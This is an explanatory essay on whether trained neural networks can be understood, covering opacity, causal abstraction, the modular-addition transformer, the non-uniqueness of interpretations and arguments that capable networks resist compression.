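# Can neural networks be understood? The arguments that they cannot, and what would test them

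## What does it mean to say that a neural network cannot be understood?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the order of the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers used in them, and those numbers determine what the network does. Chatbots, face recognition and some loan-scoring software work this way. The people who build a network can read every number in it, but in most cases they cannot explain how the numbers produce its behaviour.

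Many researchers regard this as a gap that better tools will narrow. Others think nobody will ever understand a trained network, whatever tools anyone builds. The disagreement matters for regulation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI, which the philosophers Kästner and Crook discuss in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, required the human overseer of a high-risk system to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of that system. Whether any overseer could comply depends on what "understand" means there and on how strong a claim of impossibility the pessimists have established.

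### Weights, activations, neurons and layers

A network small enough to print shows the parts. Suppose a bank sorts loan applications by two figures, the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in units of $10,000:

- surplus = max(0, income − debt)
- heavy debt = max(0, debt − 3)
- score = surplus − 2 × heavy debt

The bank lends if the score is 2 or more. "Surplus" and "heavy debt" are neurons, units that multiply each incoming number by some factor, add up the results, and apply a simple function to the sum (here, replacing anything negative with zero). The multipliers and constants in the three formulas are the weights, which stay the same for every applicant. The activations are the values the neurons take for one applicant. Someone with an income of 8 and a debt of 5 gets a surplus of 3 and a heavy-debt value of 2, so the score is 3 − 4 = −1 and the bank refuses. The two neurons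 work side by side on the same inputs, so they form a layer. Larger networks stack dozens of layers, each computing on the activations of the layer before, and the largest language models have trillions of weights.

A person wrote the labels "surplus" and "heavy debt" for this example; training does not produce them. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on past applications, and measures the error L between the outputs and what actually happened to the loans. For each weight w, it then calculates how the error would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error: w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After very many repetitions, the error is small. Training a language model begins the same way, with the next word of a text as the right answer. Nobody decides that a particular neuron should track heavy debt.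 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

The situation is odder because all the numbers are open to inspection. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagined a neuroscience that had recorded every connection and every cell's activity, and observed that artificial networks already offered this. Researchers also have the learning rule and the network's entire history of training examples, and they can run virtually any experiment they like. Yet they still lacked a meaningful understanding of how the networks worked.

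Gao and Ganguli's idea of what was missing came from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers can say a good deal about how water will flow without running a full numerical simulation each time. If the only way to predict what a brain circuit does were to simulate it in every detail, Gao and Ganguli would hesitate to say that anyone understood it. The loan classifier easily meets Feynman's standard. Income affects the score only through the surplus neuron, and surplus only adds to the score, so we can tell without computing a single case that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Reading through a trillion unlabelled weights gives us no such conclusions. By 2015 there were already a few general results, for example on how the complexity of what a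 network can compute grows with its number of layers, but they did not explain what any particular trained network was doing.

### Features, circuits and mechanistic interpretability

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents internally. In the loan classifier, each feature has its own neuron. More often, researchers look for features as directions. The activations of a thousand neurons can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present. One reason researchers look beyond single neurons is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than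 it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. The distinction matters for any argument about understanding because anyone with the weights can locate a vehicle, but a claim about its content needs evidence of what activates it and what its activity does later in the network.

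A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation, typically by combining features. The heavy-debt neuron and the −2 weight that connects it to the score form a tiny circuit that penalises debts above $30,000. Circuits in trained networks may not resemble anything a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as people do, it used Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only after the transformer had learned it, which shows that people can sometimes understand a network's method even when it is unfamiliar.

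Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main approach as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. We could test the heavy-debt neuron in the loan classifier by forcing it to zero. If its label is right, the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 5 should now get the loan, and the score does rise from −1 to 3. Tests like this measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

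How to divide a network into parts is an open problem. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct set of parts, though many researchers write as if there were. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the real one, and a way of dividing a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention. If they are right, a failure to find the one true list of features would not show that nobody can understand the network.

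### Four things that people call understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. They are right to treat these goals as alternatives. Predicting what a network will output, explaining why it produced a given output, changing its behaviour on purpose and guaranteeing that it will never do a particular thing are different achievements, and someone can manage any of them without managing another.

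Prediction is the easiest standard of understanding to meet. A second copy of the bank's classifier predicts every decision of the original without error, but its owner may have no idea why anyone gets a loan. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued that a perfect oracle of this sort would not count as a scientific theory, because its users could not grasp how the predictions come about. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, builds on their argument, claiming that neural networks now predict the firing of brain cells far better than the older hand-written equations did but give neuroscientists less insight into what the cells compute. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a similar case in astronomy, where for a thousand years epicycles, circles moving on circles, gave usable predictions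 of the planets' positions but did not explain why the planets moved.

One can also explain a decision without being able to predict others. The refused applicant might learn that the bank would have lent if the debt had been $40,000 instead of $50,000. This is useful to the applicant, and it is true (for that income, and debts between $30,000 and $80,000, the score is 14 − 3 × debt, with debt in units of $10,000, so it reaches 2 at a debt of exactly 4). An income of $110,000 would also have been enough. Researchers call such statements counterfactual explanations, and can produce them for large classifiers by trying out altered inputs, without looking inside the network. But neither statement gives any idea of what will happen to the next applicant. Kästner and Crook make the general point that explanations of single decisions, however many one collects, do not add up to an account of how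 the system works or what it will do in new circumstances.

The bank needs to know even less to change the classifier's behaviour. It can lower the threshold from 2 to 1, so that more people get loans, or train the classifier further on new examples. Developers routinely change language models through further training without being able to say which mechanisms they have altered. But they cannot easily tell what else has changed besides the behaviour they were targeting.

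A guarantee is the most demanding of the four if it has to come from the network itself, but otherwise it can require no insight at all. If the bank adds a rule after the network that rejects every loan above $500,000, it knows for certain that no such loan will go out, but it has learned nothing about the weights. Conversely, a researcher might explain most of a large classifier and predict 99.9 per cent of its decisions, and still miss the rare combination of inputs that leads to a disastrous decision.

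Kästner and Crook describe a mistake made by CLIP, a network trained to match images with the texts that accompany them on the internet. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture would not have explained why it counted for more than the fruit. Researchers then examined the inside of the network and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and others of its type easy to predict. People want explanations of a network's mechanisms mainly because they allow such predictions, but the finding about labels does not rule out unrelated weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

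An argument against one of the four therefore doesn't count against the others unless someone shows how they are connected. Many of the pessimistic arguments are most convincing against the possibility of guarantees, but people then cite them to argue that explanation is impossible.

### Four senses of "cannot"

The word "cannot" is just as vague. In its strongest sense, it means that something is logically impossible, so that no being could do it with any amount of time. For example, if the surplus neuron is replaced with two identical copies, each contributing half as much to the score, every decision stays the same, so nobody can work out from the decisions alone which of the two networks the bank is running. Anyone who can open the file with the weights can tell, so the impossibility holds only under a stated limit on access. Impossibility proofs often depend on such limits, and people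 tend to leave them out when they repeat the conclusion.

A task may instead be possible but computationally infeasible. A larger classifier with ten inputs, each of which can have a hundred values, has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible applications, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. For a language model that reads a thousand word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible inputs is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, and no physical computer will ever list them. Kästner and Crook rely on this when they say that testing alone will often fail to rule out unforeseen failures. Strictly, the arithmetic rules out only exhaustive checking. In the small classifier, looking at a few signs was enough to show that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, and that fact also covers every possible applicant. It is harder to establish how often large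 networks allow such shortcuts, and some of the mathematical results on this are discouraging.

"Cannot be understood" can also mean that an explanation might exist, and a machine might even find it, but no person could take it in. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article. Krenn also thinks that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Whether something can be understood in this sense therefore depends on how much help a person is allowed.

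In its weakest sense, "cannot" means that nobody has managed it so far. That kind of claim can become outdated, and Gao and Ganguli made theirs in 2015. In 2026, Cammarata wrote that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. inneratom-ai (2026) disputes this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, using measurements on 23 models.

Arguments that a neural network cannot be understood are either in-principle or empirical. The conclusion of an in-principle argument is that, within stated limits, understanding is impossible no matter what tools people use or how much time and effort they spend. The conclusion of an empirical argument is that people have not understood the network, or are unlikely to, based on what researchers have tried and found. Empirical arguments can be very good, but they cannot establish that a network will never be understood. Neither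 can an in-principle argument that rests on an unproved claim about real networks.

### Humphreys on opacity

Philosophers call a process opaque when it is closed to understanding, and most discussions of opacity start from work on computer simulations, which are programs that trace how a system such as the weather develops. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every element of the process that is epistemically relevant, which roughly means relevant to knowing or justifying its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X could not possibly know all of those elements, "given the nature of X".

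Both of Humphreys's definitions make opacity relative to an agent. The loan classifier is opaque to an applicant who has never seen the formulas but transparent to anyone who has read them above. Essential opacity, the stronger notion, is relative to a kind of agent rather than a particular person at a particular time, so a process may be essentially opaque to human beings but not to a knower with a larger memory. A writer who cites Humphreys to call networks "inherently opaque" omits the agent and treats opacity as a property of the network alone.

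The definitions are also easy to satisfy, since a single relevant element that X does not or cannot know is enough. Humphreys held that most simulations qualify, because they involve so many fast computations that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), from the blog *Crooked Timber*, applies the idea to language models on the ground that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time. That is fair, but people generally hope to work out what the steps amount to afterwards, slowly and with instruments, rather than in real time. Humphreys also allowed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation. Human nature would not have changed, which suggests that some of what looks essential depends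 on the methods available.

It is also unclear which elements count as relevant, and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) presents this as a dilemma. If a simulation is divided into large steps, a scientist can know them all, so it is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. The dilemma applies almost unchanged to networks. No one will ever check each multiplication in a language model. If the relevant elements are instead features and circuits, whether people can know them is an open question about particular networks. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This fits how researchers talk about progress better than a yes-or-no definition does.

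Even knowing every element would not be enough for understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows each molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and the reader would still have to find turbulence and temperature in it.

### Four questions for any argument

An argument that people cannot understand neural networks is hard to assess until it has answers to four questions.

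1. Which networks does it cover? It cannot be every network, because the loan classifier is one and a child could master it. Some arguments concern the space of all possible networks above a certain size, and show that parts of this space defy explanation. Training reaches only some of the space, and perhaps an unusually orderly part of it, so a separate premise has to connect the result to networks that people use.

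2. How complete must the understanding be? An account of every weight is a different goal from one that is good enough to catch a dangerous behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, reports a move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems. One can give up on the complete account, as a practical matter, and keep the rest.

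3. Who must have the understanding, and with what tools? An unaided person watching the network run is in a poor position. A research group with years to spend is in a better one, and software that searches for explanations and checks them may improve it again.

4. Is each premise proved, or is it a claim of fact about real networks? A theorem needs checking for its assumptions, a claim of fact for its evidence.

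People often say that nobody could follow the billions of multiplications behind one word of a chatbot's reply. In this claim, which covers every large network, trained or not, understanding means following every multiplication without tools. The claim is true because people calculate too slowly. But it would also be true of a program that uses billions of operations to multiply two large tables of numbers and add up the result, and any programmer can explain that program in a sentence.

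## Is there anything in a network to understand beyond the numbers?

People who call a neural network "just numbers" can mean opposite things. Some mean that programmers already understand it, because they know every operation it carries out. Others mean that nobody will ever understand it, because the numbers have no meaning anyone could recover. Both views start from the undisputed fact that a network consists of weights, activations and arithmetic.

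### Two opposite uses of "just numbers"

Policymakers often assume that anyone who knows a network's algorithm can explain its results, according to Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his recorded talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* He has found that people who work on regulation are surprised to hear that a network's programmer cannot say how it reached a decision. Lee asks them to imagine a bank that must be transparent about its loans, and complies by giving each customer a file of several gigabytes with every arithmetic operation behind the decision. A customer who was refused a loan would have a complete record of the calculation but still wouldn't know why the bank refused.

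On this account, an explanation is like an algorithm in that it reaches its conclusion through a series of steps, each following an accepted rule. But it must also be short, because people struggle with a few dozen steps. An explanation that runs to billions or quadrillions of operations is "not useful to humans", according to Lee's slides. This seems enough to reject the first view, since the file, like a second copy of the network, gives the customer the same answer again but not the reason for it.

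Lee (2022) goes further in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, and ends up near the second view. Lee argues that when a network classifies an image as a stop sign, nobody can point to a sequence of logical steps that leads to the classification, which is "more like intuition than rationality". This is a factual claim that no shorter series of steps lies between the network's arithmetic and its decision, and it doesn't follow from the size of the file.

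Walid Saba, writing for Communications of the ACM, presents the second view as a proof. There can be no explanation without semantics, meaning inner states that stand for something. There can be no semantics unless one can take a compound apart into the components that went into it. Neural networks combine their components irreversibly, so nobody can ever explain them. The first premise comes from Browne and Swift (2020). Saba credits the other two to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that networks are poor models of thought because thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. (Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.)

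Browne and Swift had hoped for explanations like this one: a network labelled a photograph "building" because neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and if the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". Saba objects that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would give the neuron an activation of 0.87, so no one can tell from the number what produced it.

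The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that we can see only the 0.87. A researcher also has the weights and can read off the inputs. In the loan classifier, a surplus of 3 may come from an income of 8 and a debt of 5, or from 10 and 7, and we could still explain the refusal. The second premise is therefore too strong. The third is also doubtful when applied to whole layers instead of single neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives every input its own pattern of activations in every layer, and it cites evidence that trained models come close to this. Fodor and Pylyshyn may still be right that networks lack something that thought requires, but that is a different question from whether people can work out what a network does.

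*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) reaches a more modest conclusion from a similar starting point. Demichelis writes that it is impossible to know what the number 0.42 at neuron 456 means, and that in fact "It means nothing." He compares this to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and pointing won't settle which. A vision system that has seen wolves only in snow may likewise attach the label "wolf" to the snow. Demichelis concludes that people can have partial interpretations of a network but never a complete and unambiguous explanation. However, a single activation such as 0.42 is only about as informative as a single letter from a book. Quine's puzzle also applies to every human speaker, and people do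 learn foreign languages.

The best-known phrase in this area is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "giant inscrutable matrices". Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, complained in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody had any idea what was going on inside them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, likewise writes that people looking inside these systems see "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Both are making empirical claims about the state of knowledge. Others repeat Yudkowsky's phrase as if matrices were inscrutable by nature.

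### Does being made of numbers rule out other descriptions?

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate that no path takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either a terrible explanation or none at all. The good explanation is that both objects are rigid and that the peg's face is about 1.33 inches across the diagonal, which is wider than the round hole. Because this explanation leaves out nearly everything about the particles, it also covers pegs of wood, steel or glass.

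Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) proposes a test for when such a description is more than a manner of speaking. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anybody has noticed it. His example is a picture of five black squares in a row, made up of 900 dots and printed several times with different amounts of random error. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, sending "five black squares, except for these nine dots" takes far fewer, because ten bits are enough to locate each exception. If half the dots are wrong, the picture is pure noise and describing it this way saves no bits. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which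 of them was right.

Researchers on complex systems have a stricter criterion, which *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) sets out. On this view, the ideal higher-level description keeps exactly the information about a system's past that is needed to predict its future, and it counts as an explanation because it doesn't require details from the level below.

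The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study anything that processes information (*Vision*, 1982): what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register, for example, adds up prices. It may do this in decimal or binary, with cogs or chips, and a mechanic could trace every cog without noticing that the machine adds. People who say that a network is just numbers are describing only the third level. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from Anthropic and others, compares a network's weights to a compiled program (the ones and zeros that a computer runs) and its activations to the computer's memory. A compiled program is also just numbers, yet engineers do recover variables and procedures from such programs.

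So being made of numbers doesn't mean that a network can only be described as numbers. But this doesn't show that any particular network has a better description. Every compiled program has one because a person first wrote the program in a readable language, and nobody did that for a trained network. Dennett's noisiest picture is made of dots like the others, but there is nothing more to find in it. Even when there is a pattern, people with access to all the numbers may not find it, as neuroscientists discovered when they tried their usual methods on a simple microprocessor. The argument needs an example of a trained network for which someone has found a higher-level description.

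### A network that adds by turning dials

The classic case is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is clock-face addition, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer of attention, the mechanism by which transformers move information between words or symbols, followed by 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and it went on to answer nearly all the others correctly.

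It does so in four steps.

1. The network turns the first number, a, into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), and does the same with the second number, b. These are the coordinates of a hand on a dial that makes k full turns while a runs from 0 to 113. The network uses five such dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values together and so add the two angles on each dial, in accordance with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. The result is a hand at the position for a + b.

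3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the hand back by the angle for c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

4. The network adds up the five dials, so that the score for c is approximately

 Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

 where αₖ is the weight it gives to dial k.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every hand points straight up and every cosine has its maximum value of 1. The network uses several dials because one alone hardly separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong ones. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the dial with k = 14 but −0.99 on the dial with k = 35. With equal weights on the five dials, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer about 1.4.

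Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the network works this way. The formula, with only five fitted weights, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers to each of 12,769 questions). Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric expressions raised the error by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines for the five dials made the network do worse than random guessing. When they instead removed everything except the five dials from its scores, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the parts that the explanation omits were making the network slightly worse.

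The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues study how the network learned. During training, the network first memorised its examples, and only after about 10,000 passes through the examples did its answers to new questions suddenly become correct, a phenomenon researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's performance depended on the five dials and found that the mechanism had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400, while its answers to new questions were still poor.

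This is a real pattern by Dennett's test, and a counterexample to Saba's conclusion that no explanation can ever come out of a neural network. It also meets Lee's objection for this network, because four steps do lead from the question to the answer. But one small network with a neat mathematical task is little evidence of how often large networks have such descriptions, and Nanda and colleagues pointed out that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

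Later researchers found that similar networks do not all use the same procedure. Some average the positions of the two hands instead of adding the angles, a method called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the original "clock", and a single network can contain both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these methods are versions of one strategy, so the differences need not rule out a general explanation. The strategy is related to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron responds to a set of roughly equivalent answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The number of dials this strategy needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus,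 and the networks they trained followed that rule closely. On this view, clock and pizza carry out the same strategy in different ways, so they differ at Marr's middle level.

Networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime at first seemed much harder to read, because researchers who looked for dials in them found a little of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and one can multiply two of them by adding the exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If one arranges the numbers by exponent, the many frequencies in the network reduce to a few clean dials. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in networks that generate pictures of the answer. A network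 that looks unreadable may therefore only need a different description, but researchers who are free to keep changing the description might eventually find an algorithm in anything.

### Do researchers read explanations into the numbers?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that apparently responded. They did this to expose a statistical error that was common at the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on networks, in which standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are random. A simple classifier can even learn, with some success, to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using the activations of an untrained language model. The classifier can do this because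 the activations contain traces of the words, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model computes whether a review is favourable.

Researchers had hoped to avoid such mistakes by intervening on networks. The usual framework is causal abstraction, in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the matching variables. Researchers test this by copying activations from one run into another. In the loan classifier, an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2 has a surplus of 6 and no heavy debt, so the score is 6 and the bank lends. If we paste in the heavy-debt value of 3 from an applicant who owes 6, the formulas predict a score of 0 and a refusal. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network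 does what the algorithm predicts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this sort single out one explanation. They used a network trained to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could list the possibilities. They found 85 different circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is deleted. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to map them onto the network. One computes "A or B, and not both", and the other "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

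As the networks' layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless, because two circuits may each be able to do the job alone, just as either of two cables might hold up a lamp. Some of it comes from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate. Take a neuron that adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". Both readings fit, but "it adds its inputs" is a better description than either. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, which is too few to rule out many explanations. The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks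 on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to XOR.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is more general. They prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, if there is no limit on how complicated the map may be. Their other assumptions are mild. The possible inputs form a list, though perhaps an endless one, which is true of texts. Every layer keeps the inputs distinct. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output. Finally, the network is big enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order. The reason is easy to see. If each input leaves its own fingerprint in the activations, a map of unlimited complexity can serve as a look-up table from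 fingerprints to whatever values the algorithm requires, and back to activations that yield the matching output. The algorithm is then in the map and not in the network. (The assumption about fingerprints is the same fact that counts against Saba's third premise.)

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm was a simple rule about the order of the names. With a complicated map, they reached perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

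Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every simple abstract machine, given enough freedom in how one matches the object's states to the machine's. David Chalmers and others replied that an object implements a machine only if it would also have behaved as the machine would in circumstances that did not arise. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, since it tests what happens when someone changes a variable. Sutter and colleagues have shown that the requirement is not enough without a limit on how the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables.

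### Three replies

The obvious remedy is to limit the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, the random models no longer passed, and the fit improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability. The explanation of modular addition holds up well under this limit because its map uses only ten directions and school trigonometry, which is far too simple to supply the algorithm itself. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is good evidence that they do not always. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but cannot formally justify the preference. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only partly, since Méloux and colleagues found many equally simple ones.

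Another reply is to require an explanation to correctly predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it. The complicated maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not occurred in training, as one would expect of a look-up table. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with scrambled weights, and accepting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the real network. Twenty copies are enough for the usual standard of statistical significance, and some kinds of scrambling need no retraining and very little compute. Tests like these rule out explanations that would fit anything, but they may still leave several that fit this network equally well.

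One can also accept that a network has several interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail (at the finest level, every circuit is an interpretation of itself), and tries to define when two of them are equivalent. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that explanations can still be compared objectively once researchers have said which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure error. If several tie for best, researchers should report all of them.

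How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Several explanations that agree on all the cases that matter are as good as one for predicting or changing a network's behaviour. But they are not good enough for a guarantee if they differ on untested inputs. Suppose two explanations of the loan classifier agree for incomes up to $100,000 but differ above that. A bank that has tested the classifier only on incomes in that range cannot tell which explanation to rely on for an applicant who earns more.

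Experiments could settle whether researchers are reading explanations into a given network. The researchers would first decide which maps and which kinds of algorithm to allow. Separate teams using different methods would then explain the same behaviour in the real network, in scrambled copies, and in control networks with a known algorithm built in. Each team would also predict the results of interventions that another team had chosen, on inputs unlike those already used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that one can ask whether different methods converge on equivalent features without assuming that there is one true set. If the teams find the built-in algorithms, find nothing in the scrambled copies, and agree more closely as the tests become more varied, the explanations are not inventions. If the number of surviving explanations keeps growing,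 and they contradict each other about what the network will do next, the doubters are right about that network.

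## Is a capable network too complex to be summarised?

The transformer that adds modulo 113 has a short explanation, but its task can also be stated briefly. A language model may be able to give the founding year of an obscure museum, conjugate irregular French verbs and describe a good way to repair a spreadsheet, and many people doubt that any brief explanation could account for all of this. They argue that people can understand a network only through a description short enough to take in, and that a network that does a complicated job well has no such description. If both premises are true, nobody can understand a capable network, and better tools will not help, because there is no short description to find.

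### Why a short description might not exist

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hendrycks and Hiscott quote him in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) and add an argument from file sizes. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that behaved the same way, and the large one would be unnecessary.

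Hinton's inference is weaker than it sounds, because people can miss a simple solution for a long time. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code now define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that computer scientists took decades to arrive at them. But the code is useless without a huge collection of training images, and Lillicrap and Kording think the complexity comes from those images.

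Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that the rules left out of any short list still make a large difference. The astronomical number of possible Go games, which they also mention, can't be the reason, as the game of Nim shows. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, but one rule covers them all: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column.

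Everyday knowledge looks more like Go than like Nim, because it includes many facts that nobody could deduce from others. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that matches people at many tasks has to get such information from the world and store it, so Lillicrap and Kording expect the network to be hard, and perhaps impossible, to compress.

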